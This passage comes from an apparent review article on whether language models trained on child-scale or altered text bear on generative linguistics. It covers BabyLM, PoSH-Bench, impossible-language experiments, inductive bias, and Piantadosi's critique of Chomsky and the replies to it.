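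BabyLM also provides little evidence about differences between children. For each of 16 children, Feng and Frank trained small GPT-2 models on 100,000 words from the child's home. Each model predicted speech from its own child's home better than speech from the other homes, by 0.77 bits per word on average. About 95 per cent of this advantage came from words that were missing from the training text, such as names and household terms. Scores on a grammatical test barely depended on which child the text came from. That fits the generative observation that children with different input end up with the same grammar, but some children hear 100,000 words in a month, so none of these models had learned much grammar to compare.

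### PoSH-Bench

BLiMP covers a wide range of English grammar, including much that nobody thinks is inborn. Yang and colleagues therefore built PoSH-Bench, a set of 4,500 sentence pairs for the cases that usually appear in poverty of the stimulus arguments. It covers question formation, islands, reflexives and the contraction of "want to" to "wanna". In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the reflexive has to refer to the nearer noun, so "himself" is wrong. "Wanna" is possible in "Who do you wanna kiss?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?", because there "who" is the subject of "laugh".

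They assembled training texts of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters transcribed speech, and a text of 100 million words with more writing. They also made versions of the three smaller texts without any sentence that directly supports the right rule, such as a question with an auxiliary inside the subject. The table shows how often models preferred the right sentence. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The 10- and 50-million-word transformers were trained on the versions without the direct evidence. GPT-2 is OpenAI's original model, trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

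| | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million | Five-word n-gram model, 100 million | GPT-2 | Children, younger and older groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 56 | 54 | 52 | 58 | 79 | 38, 80 |
| Islands | 68 | 72 | 82 | 64 | 95 | 55–67, 78–93 |
| Reflexives | 53 | 65 | 73 | 43 | 78 | 58, 89 |
| "Wanna" | 78 | 85 | 92 | 74 | 44 | no figures |

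The children's figures come from older experiments in which children aged three to six acted out or produced sentences. Producing a question is harder than choosing between two, so 38 per cent is not worse than guessing, and only the trend is comparable.

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers learn something about all four cases from as little as 10 million words, even without direct evidence, and that this challenges the idea that the input is too poor to learn them from. Their results for islands and reflexives support this, since the transformers did much better than the n-gram model and improved with more text. The result for "wanna" is less impressive, because the n-gram model also got about three quarters of the pairs right just by tracking which words tend to occur together.

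The result was the opposite for question formation, the classic case. The transformers were barely above chance, and they got slightly worse with more text. Yang and colleagues report that child-like text worked better than Wikipedia, but their scores show the reverse. With 100 million words, transformers scored 52 per cent when trained on child-like text and 60 per cent when trained on Wikipedia, and the LSTMs had a similar gap.

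Removing the direct evidence made no consistent difference. Transformers trained on 10 million words got 68 per cent of the island pairs right with or without it, and those trained on 50 million words did slightly better on reflexives without it. Pullum and Scholz had disagreed with Legate and Charles Yang about how often children hear the decisive sentences. For these networks, at least, that frequency seems to matter little, because they learn mostly from other sentences. The comparison is uninformative for question formation, since the networks learned almost nothing about it either way.

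GPT-2 got 79 per cent of the questions right, and GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, scored over 90 per cent in every category of the benchmark. So a system that begins without grammar can learn the structural rule from text. It is still unclear how such a system could learn it from as little language as a child hears.

Yang and colleagues tested whether built-in biases would help models learn from 10 million words of text. They first trained one model on nested brackets to make it expect hierarchy. A second weighted its attention to words by their distance in a syntactic tree. A third initially attended mostly to nearby words, a restriction that faded over training. These biases improved scores on general tests such as BLiMP, where the tree-based model scored highest, but their effects on PoSH-Bench were small and uneven. The trees helped with questions and reflexives, and brackets combined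 with the fading restriction helped with islands. The results are awkward for both sides, because general learning from 10 million words doesn't match children's performance and adding syntactic biases doesn't close the gap, although other versions might work better.

### Learning faster with age

In August 2026, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* that infants learn language far more efficiently than AI models. The article relies on interviews in *MIT Technology Review*, mainly one with Michael Frank, who said that training GPT-2 on 30 million words gives "a nonsense generator". That may be a fair description of the model's conversation, but it is too harsh a description of its grammar, because transformers of that design got more than 70 per cent of the island pairs right after training on 30 million words.

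No single study lies behind the article, but Frank published one of his own that month. He used checklists on which parents of 1,841 children in the United States, Norway and Japan had repeatedly marked the words their child could say. His model treats each word as a bucket that fills up as the child hears it. In simplified form,

odds that a child says a given word ∝ (age)^κ

where κ shows whether experience counts for more as the child gets older. If κ is 1, each hour of listening adds as much as the last. The estimates ran from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ at 12, a child whose age rises by a tenth, say from 20 to 22 months, becomes about three times as likely, in odds, to say any particular word. With κ at 1 the odds would rise by only a tenth. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" in one trip to the zoo.

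Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and measured how quickly they learned individual words. Their κ stayed close to 1. The measures are not quite the same, since children are judged by the words they say and models by how well they predict words, and what children say depends on their control of their mouths as well as on their vocabulary. Still, the difference between children and models is very large. Frank attributes children's acceleration to growing memory and processing speed, and to their use of the language they already know to interpret new words. Neither is an inborn grammatical constraint, so generative linguists can't simply count the result as evidence for their view.

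A model that learns more like a child appeared in *Science* in November 2026. According to the Russian news report *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони 2026), Uri Hasson's group at Princeton recorded eight children at home through their first thousand days and trained a separate model on each child's recordings. The models received raw sound in 20-millisecond slices, one day at a time in the original order. After about a simulated year they could recognise the sounds of English, and they then learned several thousand words at nearly the same pace as the children.

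The models learned poorly if they were trained on only part of the recordings, or without replaying the day's recordings each evening, which the researchers intended as a stand-in for sleep. This gives the BabyLM organisers' argument about memory some of the support it lacked, though replaying each day's recordings that evening is much less repetition than ten passes through a whole childhood. The result is also in some tension with Frank's, because these models did keep up with children. They differed from his in using sound, order and replay, and nobody has yet measured both kinds of model in the same way. The study tested word learning and did not set out to test grammar.

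### What children do that models mostly do not

Children can make inconsistent language input more regular. Elissa Newport and Jenny Singleton followed a deaf boy whose parents had learned American Sign Language late and used its verb forms inconsistently. He came to use those forms more consistently than either parent. Newport and Carla Hudson Kam later taught people a small invented language in which a certain word accompanied nouns only some of the time. Adults used the word in roughly the proportion they had heard, while many children always used it or never did.

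A language model has a reason not to do this. Suppose the word occurs 60 per cent of the time, and a model gives it a probability of q. The average penalty in training is

−0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂(1 − q)

Here q is the probability the model gives the more common form. The average loss is lowest, at 0.97 bits, when q is exactly 0.6, as in the data. If the model regularised like a child and set q to 0.95, its loss would be 1.77 bits, so training would push it back towards the inconsistency of the data. A program that always picks the model's most probable word would use the common form 100 per cent of the time, but the model would still have learned 60 per cent. Networks can regularise, as one showed in 1986 by producing "comed", but they stop when the data contradict the regularisation.

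Children also have a critical period, during which they learn a language better than people who start later. In 1989 Jacqueline Johnson and Newport tested 46 Chinese and Korean speakers who had moved to the United States. Those who arrived before the age of seven judged English sentences as well as native speakers did, and scores fell with age of arrival until about puberty. Newport proposed in 1990 that children learn better because they can hold less in memory, which forces them to analyse small pieces. The restriction that Yang and colleagues imposed and then relaxed is a version of this idea. It helped with broad grammar but not reliably with the disputed cases, which is modest support for Newport's proposal. In another experiment, Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues delayed a model's exposure to a second language and found no penalty for starting late. A penalty appeared only when they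 deliberately made the model less adaptable partway through training. This suggests that the critical period comes from how children mature and not from statistical learning itself.

The evidence on whether models learn in the same order as children is more mixed. In 2023, Linnea Evanson and colleagues compared 48 GPT-2 models with 54 children and found that they shared some stages but not all. Yang and colleagues' transformers did worse on questions when the subject contained a clause like "the man who the boy did see" than when it contained one like "the man who did read the book", and children have similar trouble with the first type. But children do not get steadily worse at questions with more experience.

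The linguists Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt think the course of children's language acquisition matters more than final scores. According to the University of Maryland's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026), they argue in their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald that models explain that course less well than formal linguistic theory does. They are right that most evaluations look only at the end state. But formal theory has not produced an account of learning either, as Ramchand concedes.

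### From "not from data" to "not from so little"

Today's defenders of the poverty of the stimulus argument say that children could not learn grammar from the amount of language they hear unless part of that grammar were inborn. Critics sometimes describe this as a retreat from an earlier claim that nobody could learn grammar from data at all. The record supports that description for some linguists and some arguments.

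In 1965, *Aspects* already listed "the degenerate quality and narrowly limited extent of the available data" among the reasons to expect inborn structure. Chomsky's claim about question formation also concerned what one person hears in a lifetime. A model that succeeds after training on a trillion words contradicts neither claim. Legate and Charles Yang made the quantitative argument precise in 2002, twenty years before ChatGPT, in a reply to Pullum and Scholz.

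Other arguments applied however much data the learner received. People often cited Gold's theorem, for example, as proof that correct sentences alone could never be enough. The 2015 claim by Everaert and colleagues about parasitic gaps concerned large amounts of data, whereas the 2024 paper by Lan and colleagues, now the main defence of the generative position on that construction, concerns only as much text as a child receives. Lan, Chemla and Katzir did not write the earlier review, so they did not withdraw a claim of their own, but generative linguists now defend a narrower claim.

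Neural network researchers did as much as anyone to shift the debate towards models trained on as little language as a child hears. Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argued in 2022 that models could be relevant to human learning only if their training resembled a child's, and the BabyLM organisers made 100 million words the standard. They wanted a fair test, but the limit also happened to help their opponents, because large models had already passed the easier test of learning from far more text.

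Researchers still state the argument differently. Bazin and colleagues attribute to Chomsky the view that statistical learning from correct sentences cannot produce syntax at all, and they take the failures of child-scale models to mean that this view has not been refuted. Yang and colleagues describe the input as finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, so the amount of input is part of their premise. Only the second version fits GPT-5.4's performance on their benchmark.

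Researchers can test the limited version. It would be false for question formation if a model without built-in grammar, trained on about one pass through 50 million words, formed questions as well as a five-year-old. No model has come close. Continued failure would not establish a Universal Grammar, because children could instead have better memories, richer evidence about meaning or a stronger general preference for simple rules. The experiments also barely test the version that Berwick and colleagues defend, which concerns what questions mean, because a model could choose the right string each time without representing that meaning.

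## Languages humans cannot learn, and whether models can learn them

Models trained on as little text as a child hears learn too little grammar. After 2022, critics argued that large language models have the opposite problem, which Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025) summarised as learning "too well". They said the models can learn languages that no human could, so their mastery of English explains nothing about English.

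### The argument

Generative linguists want a theory that describes every language a person could acquire and no others. Suppose a theory lets a language form questions by moving the auxiliary of the main clause, by moving the third word, or by reversing the whole sentence. It would fit English, but it couldn't explain why no known language uses the second or third method. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) quotes an email in which Chomsky compared such theories to a physicist announcing the theory "Anything goes". That theory would accommodate every law of nature, known or unknown, along with everything impossible.

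In March 2023, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull applied this standard to chatbots in a *New York Times* essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. They wrote that anyone can predict that a dropped apple will fall, but an explanation must also cover what could not happen and why. They claimed that ChatGPT and similar programs were "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" and learned humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They also thought such a program might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone. They printed a long exchange with ChatGPT about the ethics of making Mars habitable, but did not report asking it about that sentence.

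Later that year, Moro, Greco and Cappa (2023) argued in *Large languages, impossible languages and human brains* that language models have no equivalent of the languages that are impossible for humans, and so are unsuitable as models of the human language faculty. In *Embodied syntax* (2023), the linguist Andrea Moro proposed impossible languages as an objective boundary between brains and machines. In 2024 he and three colleagues, including Johan Bolhuis, wrote in a letter to *Nature* that language models can produce impossible languages at least as well as natural ones. Manova, in *A reply to Moro et alia's claim*, pointed out that neither the letter nor the 2023 article with Greco and Cappa named a model that had done so.

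Neural networks have also been compared to Ptolemy's epicycles. An astronomer can match any orbit by adding enough circles that move on other circles, so a good match does not explain the orbit. On this view, a neural network that can approximate any pattern does not explain the patterns it matches either.

This objection confuses what a system can represent with what it readily learns. Suppose an astronomer describes orbits by combining circles. A circular orbit takes one circle and an ellipse takes two, but a perfect square takes infinitely many. An astronomer who wanted to use few circles would therefore strongly favor some orbits over others, even though the method rules none out. The question for language models is whether they learn some languages more readily than others, and whether human languages are among those they learn more readily.

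### How people handle impossible rules

The argument assumes that people can't learn impossible languages. According to *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), one of the first tests of this involved Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages. In 1993 the linguist Neil Smith and his colleagues taught him Berber and an invented language, Epun, with supposedly impossible rules. Futrell and Mahowald report that he seems to have learned Epun's strange word order and its odd agreement pattern, but not a rule that placed an emphasis marker by counting words. The published results are not systematic.

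Critics of language models most often cite a 2003 brain-imaging experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, including Moro. German speakers learned real rules of Italian and Japanese and invented ones, such as putting a negation marker a fixed number of words from the start of the sentence. They learned both kinds equally accurately. The real rules activated the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region long associated with grammar, and the invented ones activated other areas. In *Impossible Languages and the Architecture of Human Grammars*, Moro regards such results as strong evidence that the limits on human languages come from the brain and not from convention. Futrell and Mahowald find them unclear. The study had few participants, and all of them already spoke a language with hierarchical rules, so the difference in brain activity might come from a lack of practice with counting rules.

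This experiment is a problem for the argument from equal facility, because people also learned the impossible rules about as well as the real ones. It supports the narrower claim that people use different mental resources for the two kinds of rule. Researchers cannot raise children on an impossible language, so nobody knows what children would do with one.

### Training GPT-2 on altered English

For years the critics could cite only one experiment, in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers (2020) found that recurrent networks learned subject–verb agreement well even from partly reversed sentences. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, ran a much broader test in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024).

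They rewrote every sentence in the BabyLM competition's English text according to fixed rules. The table shows some of these rules applied to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." Most of the rules move tokens rather than whole words, and GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into three tokens, "books", "he" and "lf".

| Language | Recipe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
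| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering within every three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Partial reversal | Everything after a randomly placed R runs backwards | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Full reversal | The whole sentence runs backwards | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
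| Word hop | The verb's ending becomes a marker, S for singular, four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

The control for the shuffles was plain English. For the reversals it was English with an R inserted but nothing reversed, and for the hops it was English with the marker directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf".

For each language, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, five times with different random starting points. During training, they measured the models' perplexity, or uncertainty about the next token, on 10,000 new sentences of the same language. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

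The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles. Local shuffles were easier when the groups were smaller. Plain English was the easiest language in this family throughout training. The reversed languages came much closer to their control, and the hop languages were barely distinguishable from their control.

Average perplexity can hide difficulty with a single rule, so a second experiment tested only how well the models predicted the markers in the hop languages. They did best when the marker came right after the verb, worse when it came four tokens later, and worst when it came four words later. They still learned the counting rules to some degree.

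In a third experiment the researchers swapped the models' internal states between sentences with singular and plural subjects. In all three hop languages, information about the subject's number stayed at the subject for about three layers and then moved to the last token before the marker. The control model reached this solution sooner. Kallini and colleagues present the shared mechanism as a natural solution to an unnatural rule. A defender of Moro could cite the same result, since Musso's participants used different parts of the brain for the two kinds of rule, whereas these models used the same mechanism for both. However, the swaps traced only how the models carry the subject's number to the marker, not how they count.

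Kallini and colleagues rejected the claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily. They suspected that the models' preference for possible languages comes from information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to stand close together. In "big brown box", "brown" predicts "box" better than "big" does, and it stands closer to "box". A model trained to predict the next token uses such short-range connections first, and shuffling breaks them up.

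### Whether these were the right impossible languages

The shuffles provide the clearest results, but the random shuffle was bound to be hard to learn. A nine-token sentence with no repeated tokens has 362,880 possible orders, so shuffling it at random can add as much as 18.5 bits of uncertainty, or about two per token. That can quadruple perplexity for any learner, human or machine. The fixed shuffle is a better test, because anyone who knows the rule can recover the English sentence, and an ideal learner would find the shuffled language as predictable as English.

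Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, dismiss the fixed shuffle too, because it uses a different arbitrary order for every sentence length, so the model has to learn many random languages instead of one. They think the important result is that the same models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They argue that finding languages a model learns badly is therefore unsurprising and doesn't count against Chomsky.

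The theorems also undermine the 2023 essay's claim that such programs are "by design, unlimited" in what they can learn, because they imply that every learner must be worse at some things. Bowers and Mitchell defend a more reasonable position, that the models' biases are the wrong ones. But they treat success on some impossible languages as a refutation of the models, and Futrell and Mahowald reply to their critics that people passed the same test in Musso's experiment.

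The most precise objection to the hop languages came from Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. Linguists say that human grammars relate distant words by structure, as the English question rule does, and not by counting. A test should therefore compare a long-distance rule based on counting with one based on structure. Kallini and colleagues compared a marker four words from the verb with a marker next to it, so the models might have had trouble with the distance and not with counting.

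Hunter sketched a better comparison. In one language the marker comes four words after the verb, and in the other it comes after the verb's object, however long that is:

- Counting: "He clean the bookshelf with glee S" and "He clean it with a big S red broom".
- Structure: "He clean the bookshelf S with glee" and "He clean it S with a big red broom".

The second language is hard to build because a program has to find where each object ends, and linguists disagree about some cases. Hunter also sketched a version that counts from the position of the auxiliary, but its structural marker always follows a verb, which makes the marker easier to predict. He took no position on whether language models would prefer the structural rule. His objection shows that the hop experiments leave the matter open, but it does not apply to the shuffle experiments.

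### Other languages and larger models

Two 2025 studies repeated the experiment beyond English and reached opposite conclusions. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues used texts with the same content in 12 languages, with about 10 million words in the English version. They trained small GPT-2 models on the original texts and on shuffled or reversed versions. The models learned the original more easily than every altered version in all the languages except Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens made no significant difference.

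In a comparison of all the languages together, Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three. A simple classifier given only the perplexities separated real from impossible languages with a score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. This is a harsh test, because perplexity also depends on how a language's words divide into tokens.

Yang and colleagues also tested word orders that are merely unattested. Of the 24 ways to order "the", "three", "interesting" and "books", linguists have found some in many languages and others in none. Models trained on text with a consistent but unattested order, such as "books three the interesting", had lower perplexity than models trained on the natural text, probably because real languages have exceptions, such as "a beautiful five days", and text without exceptions is more predictable. In a test with sentence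 pairs, models trained on either of two unattested orders preferred their own order less reliably than models trained on natural text did. Yang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has a soft preference for human-like languages, weaker than people's.

In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) tested whether GPT-2 learns altered versions of nine languages as easily as the originals, using 90 million tokens of Wikipedia for each language. In most cases it did, and sometimes it learned the altered version more easily. Perplexity varied much more between languages than between a language and its altered versions. They concluded that GPT-2 does not systematically separate possible languages from impossible ones.

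The choice of alterations probably explains part of the disagreement. One of Ziv and colleagues' alterations swapped only the first and third tokens of each sentence, which leaves a 20-word sentence almost unchanged, so the average could hardly move. Another was full reversal, which mirrors every tree but preserves its hierarchical structure. They count it as impossible because it disrupts the relations between pronouns and the words they refer to, but it is a weaker example of an impossible language than a rule based on counting. Even Kallini's models had learned reversed language fairly easily. Across all three studies, scrambling whole sentences makes a language hard for GPT-2 to learn, while reversals, small swaps and counted markers add little difficulty.

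Newer experiments suggest that the extra difficulty of learning impossible languages shrinks as models get more text or more parameters. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports results for small GPT-2 models trained on reversed English and on English that marks negation according to whether the number of words is odd or even. On a small dataset, the final training loss was 2.19 times that of normal English for reversal and 1.96 times for the odd-or-even rule. On the BabyLM text, the ratios fell to 1.26 and 0.97, so the loss for the odd-or-even language was no longer higher than for normal English.

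*Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) found that larger models could learn shuffled, reversed and hop languages as long as the sentences kept their meaning, and that scale made the models less sensitive to structure. This is the best recent evidence for the critics, but one of the main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, which had already been trained on English. Such a model can treat a reversed sentence as English in code, which is a different task from learning the reversed language from scratch. A person who knows English could also learn the code.

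Another group tried to build the missing bias towards human-like structure into a transformer from the start. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how easily the resulting models learned natural and impossible languages. In one set of comparisons, the models still learned the impossible language more easily in every condition, though the researchers thought the bias had worked in the intended direction.

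### What would count as a fair test

The two sides would first have to agree on which languages are impossible. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible, and that Kallini's ranking of languages from more to less impossible is arbitrary. Rules based on counting are the best candidates, since linguists of different schools accept that no known language has them. Hunter's pairs would test them against structural rules that operate over the same distance.

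The two languages also need to be equally predictable for an ideal learner, because otherwise one may be easier only because it contains less information. The test also has to measure performance on the rule itself, since an average over all tokens can hide a large failure. If one token in 20 is a marker, and a model is two bits worse at predicting it in the counting language, the average rises by only 0.1 bits per token and perplexity by about 7 per cent. Testing on sentences longer or more complicated than those in training would show whether the model had learned the rule or a shortcut.

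Models should be trained from scratch, in several sizes and designs, because the existing evidence comes mostly from small GPT-2 models and the effect seems to change with scale. The last requirement is a human baseline, in which people learn the same languages from examples without being told the rule, so that the models' difficulty can be compared with measured human difficulty. Nobody has run an experiment that meets all of these requirements.

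If a model with no built-in grammar found the structural rule much easier than the counting rule, people's preference for structure would no longer be good evidence for Universal Grammar. Ziv and colleagues accept that such a result would count against the generative view. If the model learned both rules equally well, the critics would be right that its biases differ from those they attribute to people. Futrell and Mahowald endorse a less confrontational approach, proposed by Julie Kallini and Christopher Potts, which uses the pattern of successes and failures to find out which biases help a learner acquire language.

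### Learning without a restricted set of hypotheses

Behind the argument is an older assumption, that a learner generalises well only if most hypotheses are unavailable to it. Curve fitting shows why this was plausible. Suppose a learner sees two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and has to predict y when x is 3. The line y = x fits, but so does every curve of the form

y = x + c·x(x − 1)

whatever the value of c, because the last term is zero at both points. At x = 3 the prediction is 3 + 6c, which could be any number. The data cannot choose between these curves, so the learner needs an inductive bias.

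One solution is to allow only straight lines. The learner then predicts 3 and can never fit a wild curve instead. Most generative linguists have understood Universal Grammar as a restriction of this kind.

The alternative is to allow every value of c but charge for large ones, for instance by choosing the c that minimises

(sum of squared errors) + c²

With two points, the minimum is at c = 0, so this learner also predicts 3. If the true curve is y = x² and the third point is (3, 9), the flexible learner minimises (6 − 6c)² + c², which gives c = 36/37, or about 0.97. It then predicts 15.7 at x = 4, where the true value is 16. The learner restricted to straight lines fits the best line through the three points and predicts 11.7. Both learners made the same reasonable prediction from two points, but only the flexible one could get close to the true curve after seeing the third.

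Statisticians knew about such penalties long before neural networks became large, but they still expected models with too many parameters to overfit, which means memorising chance patterns in the training data and failing on new cases. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as statisticians expected. The error peaks around the point where the model can just fit every training example, then falls again as more parameters are added, often below the earlier minimum.

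Polynomials show how this can happen. If we have ten noisy measurements of something that follows a straight line, exactly one polynomial with ten coefficients passes through all ten points, and it may swing wildly. With a thousand coefficients, infinitely many polynomials pass through the points, and a learning method that favors small coefficients can choose one that swings much less.

Training can favour simple solutions even if nobody programs that preference in. Suppose training has to make two numbers, a and b, add up to 2, and both start at zero. The usual procedure changes each number in proportion to its effect on the error, and the effects are equal, so a and b rise together and stop at 1 and 1. The values 100 and −98 fit the data just as well, but training never reaches them. Futrell and Mahowald cite evidence that large networks, though far more complicated, also tend towards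 simple functions, partly because of how training proceeds, and that this tendency is stronger in more flexible networks.

One such preference is for low sensitivity, meaning that a small change in the input seldom changes the answer. Whether a string has an odd or even number of ones is maximally sensitive, because changing any digit reverses the answer. Transformers can represent such functions but seldom learn them, because the parameter settings that compute them are fragile. Human languages also seem to lack rules of this kind. No known language requires words to contain an odd number of some sound, and few people can quickly work out whether a man who is "not not not not not wearing a tie" is wearing one. The 2026 result for odd-or-even negation shows that a model can reach low perplexity despite this preference, but it does not directly contradict the preference, because perplexity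 is averaged over whole texts.

### What this undermines, and the generative answer

Generative linguists argued that learners must be restricted, that languages share universal patterns, and that the restrictions therefore probably cause the patterns. Large networks contradict the first claim, because they generalise well even though they can represent a vast range of patterns. Futrell and Mahowald say that inborn restrictions remain a viable hypothesis, but one that now needs independent evidence. Learners still need an inductive bias, and both learners in the example above had one. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) notes that one such bias, a preference for simple functions, is a good bet on average but not necessarily the best for a given task.

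Generative linguists reply that if learners had only a soft preference against counting rules, a few of the world's thousands of languages should still have such rules, and linguists know of none. Defenders of soft biases can answer that a mild preference, acting on every generation of learners, might remove them almost completely. Hunter explains that generative linguists make a stronger claim, that no child would develop a counting rule in the first place. The absence of counting rules in today's languages fits both accounts.

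Futrell and Mahowald object that generative theories don't clearly pass the test either. An incorrect rule for forming questions produces sentences such as "Is the man who tall is in the room?", and these belong to a class of languages that formal versions of Minimalism can also generate. A generative linguist can fairly reply that the theory restricts the structures behind the sentences and not just the strings, but then showing that a network can produce impossible strings is not enough to disqualify the network.

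Soft preferences are also more familiar to generative linguistics than the dispute suggests. In *Aspects*, Chomsky proposed an evaluation procedure that ranks the grammars compatible with a child's data, which is a preference among hypotheses rather than a ban. He wanted to know how the ranking works, and the generative position is strongest on this question. He considered the linear rule for questions simpler than the structural one, yet children settle on the structural rule. If he is right, children's measure of simplicity is not the obvious one, and it has to favour structure over word order.

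A preference for compact grammars could explain why the transformers that Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained on artificial English learned a rule based on sentence structure rather than one based on word order. But networks trained on real speech to children tended towards the word-order rule, so nobody has yet shown that a general preference for simplicity, applied to what children hear, leads to the grammars children learn.

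## The claim that language models refute generative linguistics, and the replies

Linguists began arguing about what large language models meant for their theories before there were decisive experiments. In 2023 the Berkeley psychologist Steven Piantadosi posted a paper on LingBuzz, an online archive that generative linguists use. The revised version, *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi 2024), came out in a book honouring the linguist Dan Everett. It argues that Chomsky's school cut itself off from neighbouring sciences, and that engineers have solved its problems, or soon will, without using its ideas.

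Piantadosi begins with a story that ChatGPT wrote in early 2023 about how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier. The story is grammatical and its plot is coherent. A Google search for its opening words found no match, so the model was probably not copying. In the preprint, he claimed that such models undermine "virtually every strong claim" generative linguists had made for innateness. The published abstract omits "virtually every", and a postscript answers the critics who had replied in the meantime.

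### Whether a model is a theory

Piantadosi thinks a trained language model is itself a theory of language. He explains this with a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. One equation covers both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

If the force at distance 2 is a quarter of the force at distance 1, the best value of α is 0, which gives the inverse-square law. If it is half, the best value is 1. Choosing α is therefore choosing between theories. Piantadosi says that training a language model does the same with billions of adjustable numbers, and that the result is the theory that best predicts the text. He also rewrites the equation in a form that makes the same predictions but hides the two laws. A reader would have to work out what α means, but the equation would still contain the theory. He considers the obscurity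 of a neural network a practical problem of the same kind.

Ramchand replies that the physicist had two hypotheses and wrote them into the equation. A neural network can approximate almost any relation, so researchers can train one without a hypothesis, and they can't tell afterwards which equation it has approximated. A network could predict the force at every distance without giving physicists the inverse-square law.

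Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, likewise hold that a scientific theory must explain as well as predict. Onea, Kobayashi and Wurmbrand (2025), in *No*, imagine a sealed box that always forecasts tomorrow's weather correctly, which hardly anyone would call a theory of meteorology. They add that by Piantadosi's reasoning a person who speaks English is a theory of English, since a brain, like a language model, has an initial structure that experience adjusts.

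Researchers can open a language model, unlike the sealed box, and inside some models they have found a shared mechanism for questions and clefts. But as Onea and colleagues say, the theory is then what the researchers found, not the model. Piantadosi answers that some systems may have no theory simple enough to understand. Nobody can explain simply why an IBM share has exactly the price it has, and language might be like that. He could be right, but a model's fluency does not show that he is.

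Other critics compare language models to flying machines. Kodner and colleagues say that the models bear on human language as aeroplanes bear on how birds fly. Ginsburg (2025), in *Large Language Models and Minimalism*, quotes a similar remark by the linguist Roni Katzir, who wrote in 2023 that learning about people from a language model would be like finding that a new drone had accidentally solved a puzzle about bird flight. The comparison can be used to defend theories of the human mind, but not claims about what machines cannot do. An aeroplane does not explain how birds fly, but it does refute the claim that nothing can fly without flapping. Everaert and colleagues had made a claim of that kind when they wrote that statistical tools would not work for parasitic gaps.

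Jonathan Rawski and Lucie Baumont replied in a single page, "Modern language models refute nothing". By Piantadosi's account, they accused him of a logical error, inferring that models work as people do because they behave as people do. Similar behaviour does not prove a similar mechanism, just as being wet does not prove that someone has been swimming. He grants this but answers that science rarely proves anything by deduction. In his example, a working steam engine makes thermodynamics more credible without proving it.

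How strongly the similarity between human and model sentences supports a shared mechanism depends on how likely a different mechanism is to produce the same similarity. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people and models produce sentences in the same way, and that a shared mechanism would certainly make their sentences similar. If a different mechanism would do so half the time, seeing the similarity raises the chance to only 18 per cent. If a different mechanism would do so once in a hundred times, the chance rises to 92 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, but Onea and colleagues point out that models of different designs and sizes do about equally well, which suggests that many mechanisms can produce human-like text.

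### Innateness

Piantadosi argues against innateness on the grounds that language models learned most of the relevant patterns without what generative linguists had said a learner must have. Engineers built in no island constraints, rules for pronouns or preference for hierarchy. Andrew Carnie, in the textbook from which Piantadosi learned syntax, claims to prove that parts of syntax must be innate because nobody can learn an infinite, productive system. Piantadosi counters with a 2007 theorem by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi, who showed that an ideal learner can find the right grammar among all computable ones from correct sentences alone.

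Kodner and colleagues point out that the theorem requires sentences from a certain kind of random source, much as Horning's learner did, and a learner that makes calculations no computer can carry out. They argue that a learner with limited time and data must search a restricted set of grammars. Piantadosi replies that a large set of hypotheses does not always require much data, because each bit of information can cut the likely hypotheses in half, so forty bits would be enough to pick one out of a trillion. This is a good answer about data, but a learner that tried a trillion grammars one by one would still take a very long time.

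Kodner and colleagues also deny that neural networks are blank slates. In 2020 Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on a small dataset that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Transformers, and LSTMs with an attention mechanism, apparently learned the hierarchical rule, while LSTMs without attention learned the linear one. Piantadosi accepts that every learner has biases and says that "relatively unconstrained" better describes what he meant.

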